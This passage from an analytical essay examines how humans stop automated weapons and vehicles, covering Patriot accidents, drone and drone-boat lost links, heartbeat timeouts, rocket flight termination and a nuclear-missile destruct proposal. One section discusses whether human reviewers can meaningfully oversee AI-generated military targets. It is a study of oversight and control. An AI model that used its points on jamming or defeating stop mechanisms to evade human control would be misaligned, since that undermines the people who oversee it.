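In 2004, at the Army's request, an Army Research Laboratory team studied the Patriot accidents. Hawley described its findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The team blamed automation bias, the habit of deferring to the machine, but was careful not to blame the crews too much. Designers had automated every function they could and left people to watch for errors, and the Army had then taught those people that errors were unlikely. An operator who overrules the software under these conditions goes against both his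 training and his experience, since the system has usually been right.

Automation bias weakens the "decide" step in the stop chain, because the operator may see the warning signs and still let the shot go ahead. Experience does not reliably protect against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that interface design can contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

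Loss of vigilance makes operators less likely to notice a problem in the first place, because people find it hard to keep watching closely when almost nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Defense Science Board figures, about 60 Patriot batteries deployed over 30 days had nine missile engagements, or about one for every 200 days a battery was deployed. An operator who has had little to do also needs time to work out what is happening, and has to do so during the minute of panic.

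Mode confusion occurs when an operator gives a machine the right command for the mode they think it is in, but the machine is in a different mode. The order to bring the launchers to ready is a clear example. Mode confusion is especially dangerous with Patriot because doing nothing prevents firing in one mode and allows it in the other. An operator who is unsure of the mode therefore can't rely on doing nothing to prevent a launch.

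The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes may have been confused in a related way in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* describes evidence that the ship's Aegis combat system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. When the crew looked up the old number, they may have received data on the Navy aircraft. That would explain why several of them reported that the airliner was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing.

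The two Patriot accidents are too few to show how much each mechanism contributed, especially since both also involved bad identification or a false track. They fit what psychologists had already found about people supervising automation, which is why Hawley was not surprised by them. But nobody can calculate from them how often a bored or trusting operator will miss an error.

### What better design and training can restore

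The Defense Science Board thought that the designers and the Army had given Patriot's operators an impossible job and could give them a better one. It found the system's operating protocol "largely automatic" and recommended more operator control, which would require changes in software, displays and training.

The Army's most useful change was a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. Like putting launchers on standby, this keeps them from firing, but it leaves them ready to fire. If a distracted or confused operator does nothing, the battery holds fire, so protecting a friendly aircraft no longer depends on someone noticing the error in time.

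Under that default, a distracted operator may now let in an enemy missile. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. Earlier in the war, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable one. A rule that prevented the two mistaken shootdowns but also those nine engagements would have done more harm than good if the missiles had carried the chemical warheads that commanders feared.

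The Army changed its training less than its equipment. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team also tried out a course with expert instructors and deliberate practice, and reported positive results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Soldiers also kept moving to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

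By 2017, according to Hawley, tests of new Patriot software were still producing incidents like those in Iraq, particularly when events departed from the script. That is discouraging, because operators are supposed to be most useful in unscripted events. Training might still work, since the Army never fully tried what he recommended. But a force that relies on a human veto needs instructors and years of practice, and the Army had not provided them.

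Better displays are more promising. On the Vincennes, the Aegis system had accurate data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the screen had no indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads or on paper during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built the system, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s without success. It would have been cheap to add and might have corrected the crew's central mistake.

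In his CNAS paper, Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, argues that the Vincennes crew were overloaded and that more automation, not less, might have prevented the attack. He also cites an analysis that attributes about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentified targets, and adds that people made most of those errors. This is a fair warning against assuming that human judgment is the safe option. An operator who can veto the software's decisions can block correct ones as easily as wrong ones, so the veto helps only if the operator has information that the software lacks.

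Work also says that Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control. An operator can change the mode in a moment, but understanding the situation takes longer. In December 2024, for example, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and forcing its crew to eject. An investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. The radio call "Stop shooting at us" came afterwards, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

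### Whether people checking AI-generated targets have time

The same worry now applies to the staff who choose what to bomb, as well as to missile crews. During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used Maven, a system that analyses drone footage and other data to find possible targets and has Anthropic's Claude model built in. Software suggests a target, and a person decides whether to attack it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

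In an April paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) similarly argued that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It cited reports that AI had sped up target production beyond what human staff could sustain, along with targeting errors in the same campaign. It also cited an 11 March letter in which senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the bombing of a school and civilian casualties in Iran.

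These facts justify the question but don't settle it. A wrong strike in a campaign that used AI may have come from the AI, an old map or a human analyst. A higher number of targets doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each one, since a commander could have assigned more people. Better evidence would be how long reviewers spent on each target, how many targets they rejected, and how many of those were wrong. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop doesn't include these figures.

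ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defences. That minimum would rule out the cases where an operator has the least time to step in. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and used it to run a faulty check that confirmed the wrong answer. The exclusion for time-critical defences would also probably exempt a system like Patriot.

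People who review targets for planned strikes can wait more safely than an air-defence crew can. If they do nothing, no attack takes place, and a building will usually still be there an hour later. Their deadlines often come from the pace commanders set, so commanders can extend them. A moving launcher gives reviewers less time, but an attacker who waits loses an opportunity, whereas an air-defence battery that waits during a missile attack may lose its crew.

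They also face a difficulty that the Patriot crews did not. The RAF board could read the criteria in Patriot's software and conclude that they were too broad. ARI points out that a machine-learning system derives its own rules from data and can give confident wrong answers when conditions differ from its training data. More time helps reviewers only if they can use it to consult a source other than the AI's output, such as a recent photograph or a list of schools.

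## Drones and drone boats that lost contact with their operators

Unlike a Patriot crew, a drone's operator may be on another continent, and every command has to travel over a data link. The uplink carries commands to the vehicle, and the return link sends back video and instrument readings. If the uplink fails, the operator can watch an errant drone but can't stop it. If the return link fails, a stop command may still get through, but the operator may not know to send one.

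Either failure is a lost link, and designers program vehicles to respond sensibly on their own when one occurs. The program then takes over from the operator, so it has to work when other things have already gone wrong.

### The Reaper over Afghanistan

Early on 13 September 2009, an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone crashed into a mountain in northern Afghanistan. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) said the Air Force had lost "positive control" of it during a combat mission, and a crewed aircraft had acted to bring it down before it left Afghan airspace. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explained positive control as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it control inputs.

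The operators noticed the problem and tried to stop the Reaper, but it did not receive their commands. Its fallback seems to have failed too. According to Christian Fighter Pilot's *US Fighter Shoots Down Friendly*, a blog post relaying press reports, the loss of contact should have triggered an emergency procedure, but the Reaper kept flying towards Tajikistan. The Air Force did not give a cause at the time.

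An Air Force spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said commanders gave the order to fire on the Reaper only after exhausting every option for regaining control. An F-15E then knocked out the drone's engine with a Sidewinder missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), citing a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the drone's controller regained control at the last minute and steered it into the mountainside. If so, the missile still ended the flight, but the controller was able to choose where the drone crashed.

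Unlike most kill switches, the fighter did not depend on the drone's radio or software. But few operators could count on having this option, because a fighter had to be within reach, the drone had to be easy to catch, and the land below had to be empty. No air force could keep a fighter ready for each of thousands of small drones.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a helicopter drone weighing up to 3,150 pounds, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base if it lost contact, but a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said this "did not happen as planned". The drone flew 23 miles north-northwest, into restricted airspace around Washington.

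As with the Reaper, the aircraft stopped receiving commands and then its fallback failed too. The Navy told FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, that a software anomaly had let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that an operator's action had also contributed. Lost-link software is prone to hidden faults because it takes control only when the link is down, so it gets little use on ordinary flights.

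The operators moved to another ground control station, regained control and turned the drone back. This suggests that the drone's receiver still worked and that the fault was on the ground. A spare station would not have helped if the receiver had failed.

They also had time to regain control. IEEE Spectrum, citing The New York Times, says this took about 30 minutes, while Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), citing CNN, says about 20. According to Defense Update, the drone was still about 40 miles from the capital. At the average speed implied by either account, it would have needed at least another half-hour to get there. Even so, the military nearly sent fighters to intercept it, according to IEEE Spectrum.

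The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts and then moved the test flights to Yuma, in the Arizona desert, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). A drone that failed to turn back there would have more empty land around it, though the move itself did not fix the software.

### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy had three accidents with drone boats in tests between May and July 2025. People were close enough to tow the boats but still could not control them, so distance was not the main problem.

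In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, control software made by the defence company Anduril. More than a dozen did not follow instructions and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post quoting The Wall Street Journal, says the idled boats became a hazard to other vessels and that crews were still towing them ashore at 9 the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration.

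The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that large trials are the right place to find such problems and that engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed. Both may be right about this test. The boats had stopped themselves, so nobody had to stop them, and idling is reasonable when a boat can't process commands. But the stop chain failed at its last step, because a dozen boats sitting unlit or unexpected in a shipping area are not in a safe state.

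In the June accident, support boats were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. The Navy's statement, in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, says one drone received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the drone out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres from every other object, including the boat towing it. It sped off while still on the tow line, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, which put a person in the water.

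The towboat's captain could see exactly what was wrong but had no way to send the drone a stop command. The drone then turned and moved toward him while he was in the water. Another captain put his own boat between them while a third crew pulled the man out, about three minutes after the trouble began. Manson's account does not include how the drone finally stopped.

The Navy's contractors later fitted a physical button to block accidental commands and changed the boats to display their mode prominently. Both changes are sensible, and the display addresses the same kind of mode confusion that contributed to the second Patriot shootdown. But the button does not help someone in the water once autonomy is on. To stop the drone then, the towboat would need its own stop control, or the drone would need a cord that cuts the engine when pulled, like those on many small motorboats.

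In July a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat rammed it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed. The boat that needed to be stopped was the one still working, but the Navy declined to comment, so it is unclear whether anyone tried to stop it or whether its sensors missed the stalled boat.

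A person with direct knowledge of the June and July accidents told Reuters that both involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside companies. If that internal link fails, an operator's command can arrive by radio but never reach the engine.

### Continue, hold, return or shut down

A designer has four basic choices for a vehicle that loses its link. The vehicle can continue the mission, hold its position, return to a chosen place or shut down.

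Returning home after losing contact suits an aircraft with a safe route, but it requires working navigation and enough fuel. Holding, by circling or hovering, gives the link time to recover, but it uses fuel and makes the drone an easy target. Shutting down is usually right for a ground robot and often for a boat, but it makes an aircraft crash. Continuing may be harmless for a drone taking photographs, but an armed drone that continues can attack when nobody can call it off. Designers can also combine these responses, for example by making a drone circle for ten minutes and then fly home.

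The right action for a drone can change within seconds. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes how a Reaper landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan in August 2023 lost its uplink three seconds after touching down. Its lost-link software applied full power to take off again, a maneuver meant to carry the drone away from people and buildings. The drone lifted off nine seconds after losing the link. Six seconds later the link returned, and control went back to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at idle from the landing. The engine dropped to idle, and the aircraft stalled and hit the runway. The loss cost $21.5 million.

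The software and the radio both worked as designed, but the danger came when the radio reconnected and control passed from the autopilot back to the crew. During an outage, crews were supposed to match their controls to the drone's automatic settings or switch off the ground transmitter so that the autopilot kept control. The investigator listed both the lost link and the crew's failure to take either step as causes. That is fair, but the design gave the crew only 15 seconds to act. A drone that kept its automatic settings until the pilot's controls matched them would have been more tolerant of mistakes.

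A fallback also needs a working vehicle. In June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire on a Predator, a smaller drone than the Reaper. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that the fire damaged the data link and the flight controls and eventually stopped the engine. This was a common-cause failure, because the same fire took away both the operator's control and the drone's ability to fly its lost-link route. Another Predator lost its return link in May 2009 and never came back to base. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), nobody had located a crash site.

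### The heartbeat

To use any of these defaults, a vehicle must detect that it has lost its link. Designers often use a heartbeat, a short signal that the control station sends at regular intervals, such as once a second. Each signal restarts a timer on the vehicle. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the vehicle switches to its default.

With a heartbeat, the vehicle stops when it no longer receives a regular signal from the operator, so jamming can't block the stop command. The operator can also stop the vehicle deliberately by switching off the transmitter. But any interruption that lasts too long will also stop a vehicle that is working properly.

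Radio links often drop out briefly, for instance when a hill or a wave blocks the signal, so a timeout of one second would cause constant false stops. A longer timeout prevents most of them but lets an errant vehicle travel further. Suppose outages begin at a rate of r an hour and last m seconds on average. Suppose also that an outage is equally likely to end in any given second, however long it has already lasted. The share of outages that outlast a timeout of T seconds is then e^(−T/m), which gives:

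false stops per hour = r × e^(−T/m)

A vehicle moving at v metres a second travels this far before the default begins:

distance = v × T

Suppose a drone boat moving at 20 metres a second loses contact with its operator 6 times an hour, for 10 seconds on average. A 30-second timeout would cause 6 × e^(−3), or about 0.3, false stops an hour, and the boat would travel 600 metres after losing contact before it began to stop. If an enemy jammed the link, and there were only 2 outages an hour but they lasted 300 seconds on average, the same timeout would cause 2 × e^(−0.1), or about 1.8, false stops an hour.

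| Timeout | False stops an hour, normal conditions | False stops an hour, jamming | Distance before the default begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.2 | 1.9 | 200 m |
| 30 seconds | 0.3 | 1.8 | 600 m |
| 60 seconds | 0.01 | 1.6 | 1.2 km |
| 570 seconds | Almost none | 0.3 | 11.4 km |

Doubling the timeout from 30 to 60 seconds removes about 95 per cent of the false stops in normal conditions, but less than 10 per cent under jamming. Bringing the rate under jamming back to 0.3 false stops an hour would require a timeout of nine and a half minutes, in which the boat could travel more than 11 kilometres. Real jamming may be worse than the formula assumes, because an enemy can keep a jammer running for as long as the boat is in range.

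A heartbeat also detects only a broken link. The drone that capsized the towboat in June 2025 had just received a command, so its link was working and a heartbeat would probably have detected no fault. The signal doesn't prove that anyone is paying attention either, since a computer can send it while the operator is asleep. Railways deal with this by making drivers press a pedal or button at intervals, but a drone operator could come to press one out of habit.

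The timer should be separate from the software it is meant to stop. If the Fire Scout's timer had worked but handed control to the same faulty return program, the drone would still have flown towards Washington. A simple circuit that cuts a boat's engine avoids that problem. An aircraft needs a more complicated response, which can fail in more ways.

### Why jamming leads to drones without a link

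For an attack drone in Ukraine, stopping on lost link would often mean losing the drone. With the jamming figures above and a 30-second timeout, a drone on a 20-minute flight would have roughly a 45 per cent chance of a false stop. The enemy could in effect use its jammer as a kill switch. Designers therefore have a strong reason to make the drone continue after losing its link.

A drone that continues its mission after losing contact is not much use unless it can still navigate and hit a target. Anduril says that early in the war in Ukraine, jamming and other electronic warfare left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent, according to Chomsky, which means an army needed about seven to ten drones for each hit. Anduril sells autonomous systems and has an interest in this argument, but Semafor reported that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose targets under jamming,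 which suggests that there is real pressure to make drones more autonomous.

How long the operator is unable to stop the drone depends on when the drone takes over. If an operator picks a vehicle on the screen and the drone follows it for the last 500 metres at 20 metres a second, the operator cannot stop it for the final 25 seconds. If the drone searches for its own target after losing the link, the operator may be unable to stop it for the rest of the flight. Both drones could be labelled "autonomous when jammed", even though the operator loses far more control over the second.

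Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but while it holds, the operator can still call off an attack. An army can therefore keep a remote stop despite jamming if it accepts shorter range and lower reliability. Its enemy may not accept those limits. Semafor reported that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement for humans always to choose targets, partly because adversaries would not observe it.

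### Stopping many drones at once

The Pentagon wants naval drones that move in swarms without human command, according to Reuters. A swarm is harder to stop than a single drone, even if each drone is fairly reliable. If each drone has a 0.94 chance of stopping when ordered, and failures are independent, the chance that all ten drones in a swarm stop is 0.94^10, or about 0.54. In a swarm of 100, about six drones would keep operating.

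Stopping drones one at a time also takes too long. An operator who needs five seconds for each of 20 drones will take 100 seconds to stop them all. At 20 metres a second, the last drone could travel 2 kilometres in that time. A single command to the whole group is much faster, and drones can relay it to others outside the operator's range. But a single mistaken or forged command could then halt every drone.

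The operator must then find out which drones have stopped. A drone that does not report back may have stopped, crashed or lost its return link, or it may still be attacking. A shared heartbeat signal helps because each drone runs its own timer and stops if the signal no longer arrives, without needing a stop command. However, a jammer covering the area would trigger all the timers at about the same moment.

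Halting some vehicles in a group can endanger the rest. The July 2025 collision involved only one stalled boat and one moving boat. A safe stop for a swarm is harder to engineer than a button that cuts every engine. It has to keep the drones apart, for example by having each aircraft circle at a different height, and the drones that are still moving need to recognise the halted ones as obstacles.

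### Limits set before launch

Like the time limit in the Pentagon's directive, limits on area and fuel need neither a link nor an attentive operator.

A time limit also restricts the area a drone can reach. A drone that flies at speed v for time t can end up anywhere within a circle of area π(vt)². At 20 metres a second, 30 minutes of flight covers about 4,070 square kilometres. Cutting the limit to 10 minutes reduces this to about 450 square kilometres, because a third of the time gives a ninth of the area. A commander who knows roughly where the target is can make an errant drone much less dangerous by giving it less time to search.

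A geographic limit, or geofence, can keep a drone away from a town or border more precisely, but it only works if the drone can determine its position. Jamming can prevent that as well as cut the link to the operator. The Daily Upside, citing Reuters, reported that Ukrainian personnel found Anduril's Ghost drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. A drone can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows over time. If the estimate drifts by 50 metres a minute, it may be wrong by a kilometre after 20 minutes, so planners would have to draw the fence a kilometre inside the true boundary. A timer is a useful backup because it works even when the drone can't determine its position.

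Fuel is the crudest limit, since every flight ends when it runs out. But a Reaper can stay up for many hours, and in 2009 the one over Afghanistan was about to cross a border with its engine still running. Loading less fuel would bring an errant drone down sooner, but the Air Force buys Reapers for their long flights.

These limits do not determine what happens to a vehicle that reaches one. A boat can cut its engine and wait for a tow, as long as other vessels know it is there. A drone that reaches its time limit over a village still has to come down somewhere, and if it carries a warhead, it needs a way to make the warhead safe first.

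## Destruct systems on rockets, and why deployed nuclear missiles go without them

Rockets launched from American ranges usually carry a flight termination system, a kill switch with its own batteries and explosives. It is probably the most demanding kill switch in regular use. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, its two boosters flew on until a range safety officer, whose job is to protect people on the ground, destroyed them by radio. Nuclear missiles carry similar equipment on test flights but not when deployed, partly because generals feared that an enemy would learn to use it.

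### What the ranges require

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets common rules for American military and NASA ranges. SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* applies them, with minor changes, at a launch site in northern Sweden.

Under RCC 319, termination must be irrevocable and must keep the vehicle and its debris away from any protected area. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, explosive charges usually split the tanks to disperse the propellant. On a solid-fuelled one, they break open the casing so the motor loses pressure and thrust. The charges must not detonate the propellant. An uncrewed aircraft may not need explosives if it can move its control surfaces so that it can no longer glide.

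A receiver on the rocket picks up the radio command and passes it to an arming device, which sets off the charges. The rocket carries two receivers and two arming devices, with separate batteries, cables and connectors. Engineers mount the duplicates as far apart as they can, so that one fire or impact is less likely to destroy both. Some parts, such as the antenna, may have no duplicate. The system must also keep working if any other part of the rocket fails.

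The radio signal has to be at least 12 decibels stronger than the receiver needs, or about 16 times the power, in almost every direction around the rocket. The receiver will accept a "terminate" command only after it has accepted an "arm" command. In simpler receivers, each command is a combination of tones published in RCC 319, so the two-step sequence protects the rocket much better from stray signals than from an enemy with a transmitter.

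Most ranges allow no more than 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination action. The full delay is longer because the tracking equipment, the displays, the officer's reaction and the ground transmitter all add time. If the total is too long, the range may restrict the rocket's flight path so that an errant rocket has further to go before it endangers anyone. Few battlefield commanders can gain time to stop a weapon in this way.

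RCC 319 requires an analysis predicting, with 95 per cent confidence, a reliability of at least 0.999, or no more than one failure in 1,000 uses. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure for commercial launches and applied it to each system separately. If the ground transmitter and the equipment on the rocket both only just met it, they would both work about 998 times in 1,000. Even when the equipment works, the officer could notice a problem too late or make the wrong decision.

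Nobody proves this figure by trial, because that would take about 3,000 firings in a row without a failure. Under RCC 319, the requirement counts as met if developers follow its rules on design, component tests and checks before launch. This is sensible for familiar parts, but it makes the figure a prediction, which may be wrong for an unusual rocket.

In testing, a typical electronic part for a single flight goes through 24 temperature cycles between −34°C and 71°C. Engineers also shake a sample part twice as hard as the parts that will fly, and for at least three times as long. Independent reviewers check the software, which must have no hidden functions, and engineers test the whole system from end to end before launch. Range staff operate the control console, rather than the company or military programme that wants the flight to succeed.

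Some vehicles also destroy themselves if they lose the command signal. To reduce false stops, engineers can connect the two receivers so that this happens only when both lose the signal. If each receiver had an independent 1 in 100 chance of wrongly losing the signal on a flight, both would do so on only 1 in 10,000 flights. Either receiver can still act alone on a deliberate destruct command, so the precaution does not make a missed stop more likely.

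### Onboard rules in place of the safety officer

An autonomous flight termination system makes the decision on board the rocket. Before launch, engineers load it with limits on where the rocket may go and how it may move. During the flight, the system compares these limits with position and speed data from satellite navigation and motion sensors. If the rocket breaks a limit, behaves erratically or starts to come apart, the system fires the charges.

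SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017. Ranges wanted these systems so they could launch more often with fewer radars, transmitters and staff. An onboard system also doesn't have to wait for an officer to react, and because it needs no radio link, it still works when the rocket is out of range of a ground station.

Accurate tracking becomes essential because the system can only apply its rules to the position it calculates. RCC 319 requires at least two independent sources of tracking data, with no gap longer than three seconds. Engineers must be able to feed simulated flights into the finished system before launch. Ranges must also separately approve the replacement of radio command for each mission and vehicle.

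Duplicate computers do not protect against mistakes they share, such as engineers loading the wrong boundary into both. RCC 319 suggests a separate circuit that ends the flight if the processors stop working. But without a radio command, nobody on the ground can step in if a situation arises that the rules did not cover.

This arrangement suits rockets because the rules are relatively simple. A computer can check whether a rocket has crossed a line without recognising anything on the ground. Rules for a weapon that has to tell an army truck from a bus are much harder to write and test.

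### Starship's late break-up

On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched its Starship rocket with the Super Heavy booster for the first time, from Boca Chica in Texas. Leaking propellant caught fire and cut the connection to the booster's main flight computer, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight*. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, said the rocket lost its steering 85 seconds into the flight, Foust reported in *Starship after the dust settles*. The rocket later lost altitude and began to tumble.

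The onboard safety system then issued a destruct command. Foust attributed the command to controllers, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2023), which licenses commercial launches, wrote in a letter that the autonomous system issued it and that Starship broke up only after an "unexpected delay". According to a SpaceX statement reprinted by Tesla Oracle, the command set off all the detonators as expected, and the rocket broke up 237.474 seconds after engine ignition.

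Musk put the delay at about 40 seconds, which he called "way too long", according to MyRGV (2023). That would put the command about 197 seconds after ignition. Aerospace America reported that an engineer who studied the video frame by frame saw gas venting just after three minutes and thought it might have been the termination system at work. The exact timing is hard to confirm because the FAA did not publish the full investigation report, which contained proprietary information. SpaceX had not told Spaceflight Now when the system issued the command.

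The charges were probably too weak to break up the tanks. Foust reported that Musk suggested this in an online chat with his followers, calling for "more detonation cord", particularly for high altitudes. Musk also thought that thicker air had helped to destroy the rocket as it fell, which would mean that the kill switch damaged Starship but did not destroy it on its own.

The system had carried out the command, but the vehicle had not stopped. A controller who could see only that the detonators had fired would have had good reason to think the stop had worked. The 250-millisecond limit in RCC 319 might not have exposed the problem either, because it covers the time until the termination action, not until the rocket breaks up. During a delay as long as Starship's 40 seconds, a vehicle moving at 500 metres a second would travel 20 kilometres. A useful time limit for a kill switch has to cover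 the time until the system reaches its safe state, and somebody has to confirm that it has, for example with radar or a camera.

The investigation led to 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous safety system. In a statement, SpaceX said it had enhanced and requalified the system but did not explain how. On the second Starship flight, in November 2023, the system again triggered termination under its flight safety rules, according to an FAA account quoted by MyRGV. That is good evidence that the system could still detect a problem and act on it, but the time from the command to the break-up is a better measure of whether SpaceX had fixed the charges.

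### Frankel's plan for nuclear missiles

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to put a similar kill switch on deployed nuclear missiles. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) begins with the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Frankel suspected that such a launch had been about as likely during the Cold War as an authorised one, yet governments had spent almost nothing on ways to reverse it.

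The existing safeguards worked only before launch, and nobody could call back a missile once it had left its silo or submarine. One safeguard, the permissive action link, is an electronic lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code. The US Navy's nuclear weapons did not have these locks when Frankel wrote.

Frankel also argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had already promised to address this problem. In a 1971 agreement, they agreed to make "every effort" to render harmless or destroy a nuclear weapon involved in an accident. He pointed out that neither could do so for a missile in flight without the right equipment. His criticism is fair, but "every effort" can also mean every effort with the means available, so the agreement doesn't clearly require either country to build a destruct system.

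The technical part of Frankel's case was strong, because range safety officers could already destroy missiles on test flights. In his design, radar and satellites would detect a launch, and a control centre would check whether it was authorised. Only people with launch authority could order the missile destroyed, and a satellite would then relay the destruct code. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter would be powerful enough, even from an orbit 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre.

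Frankel preferred to destroy the warhead in space, halfway through its flight, because the rocket motors might burn out before anyone had reached a decision. Disarming the warhead by radio would be simplest, but the threatened country would still see it coming and might retaliate, so he wanted an explosion that country could observe. He even considered a very small nuclear explosion, since satellites could detect its X-rays. Putting a nuclear missile into a safe state therefore means convincing the adversary that it is harmless, as well as preventing the damage.

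### Could an enemy use the switch?

Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had already rejected the idea. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that the command feared the Soviets might find a way to blow up all its missiles in flight. The command's leader, General Thomas Power, warned that people with inside knowledge could "dud" the weapons.

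This objection is serious because an enemy with the right codes could destroy hundreds of missiles at once, while a faulty destruct system might waste one. A government that believed it had those codes might also be more willing to strike first.

Frankel had a convincing answer to the fear that an enemy would guess the codes. Each missile would hold a random 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. The missile would listen only for a short time and accept only a limited number of attempts. With n attempts and N possible codes, the chance of a correct guess is:

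P(guess) = n / N

An enemy who made 100 attempts on one missile would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of destroying it. With 100 attempts on each of 1,000 missiles, the chance of destroying any of them would be about 1 in 43,000. Intercepting one code would not help the enemy guess the others, because each code would be random and unrelated to the rest.

Theft is harder to rule out. Frankel proposed storing the codes at several sites, so that a spy at one could steal only some of them. He also suggested splitting each code into pieces, any few of which could rebuild it. Suppose there are three sites and the pieces from any two can rebuild a code. If a spy has an independent 1 in 100 chance of penetrating each site, the chance that the spy gets the code is about 1 in 3,400. If each site also has an independent 0.95 chance of being able to transmit in a crisis, the chance that at least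 two can do so is about 0.993. Splitting a code can therefore make both theft and a failure to send the stop command less likely than keeping the whole code at one site.

The calculation assumes that a break-in at one site doesn't make a break-in at another more likely, but one person may help write the codes for all three. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and his spy ring lasted until his arrest in 1985. A spy like him could defeat several safeguards at once.

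Frankel's best answer was a second code that would permanently turn off a missile's destruct system. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to launch, they could send this "disable code" to make any stolen destruct codes useless. He suggested that senior leaders keep this code to themselves even if they gave others the authority to launch, so that a rogue commander could not use it to protect an unauthorised launch.

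But leaders who used the disable code would lose the option of calling a missile back. That option matters most in launch on warning, when a country fires because it believes enemy missiles are already on their way. Frankel thought a destruct system would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was real. The system would have to stay active during those minutes, so an enemy with stolen codes could destroy the retaliating missiles. The recall option might also tempt leaders to launch on a doubtful warning, because doing so would seem less dangerous.

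Frankel's conclusion that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason to reject the system on national security grounds goes a little too far. He showed that the system's risk could be very small for an unauthorised launch in peacetime, his main concern, but he did not remove it for launch on warning. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. By that standard the missiles would not be deployed at all, since a nuclear weapon without a destruct system also carries risks.

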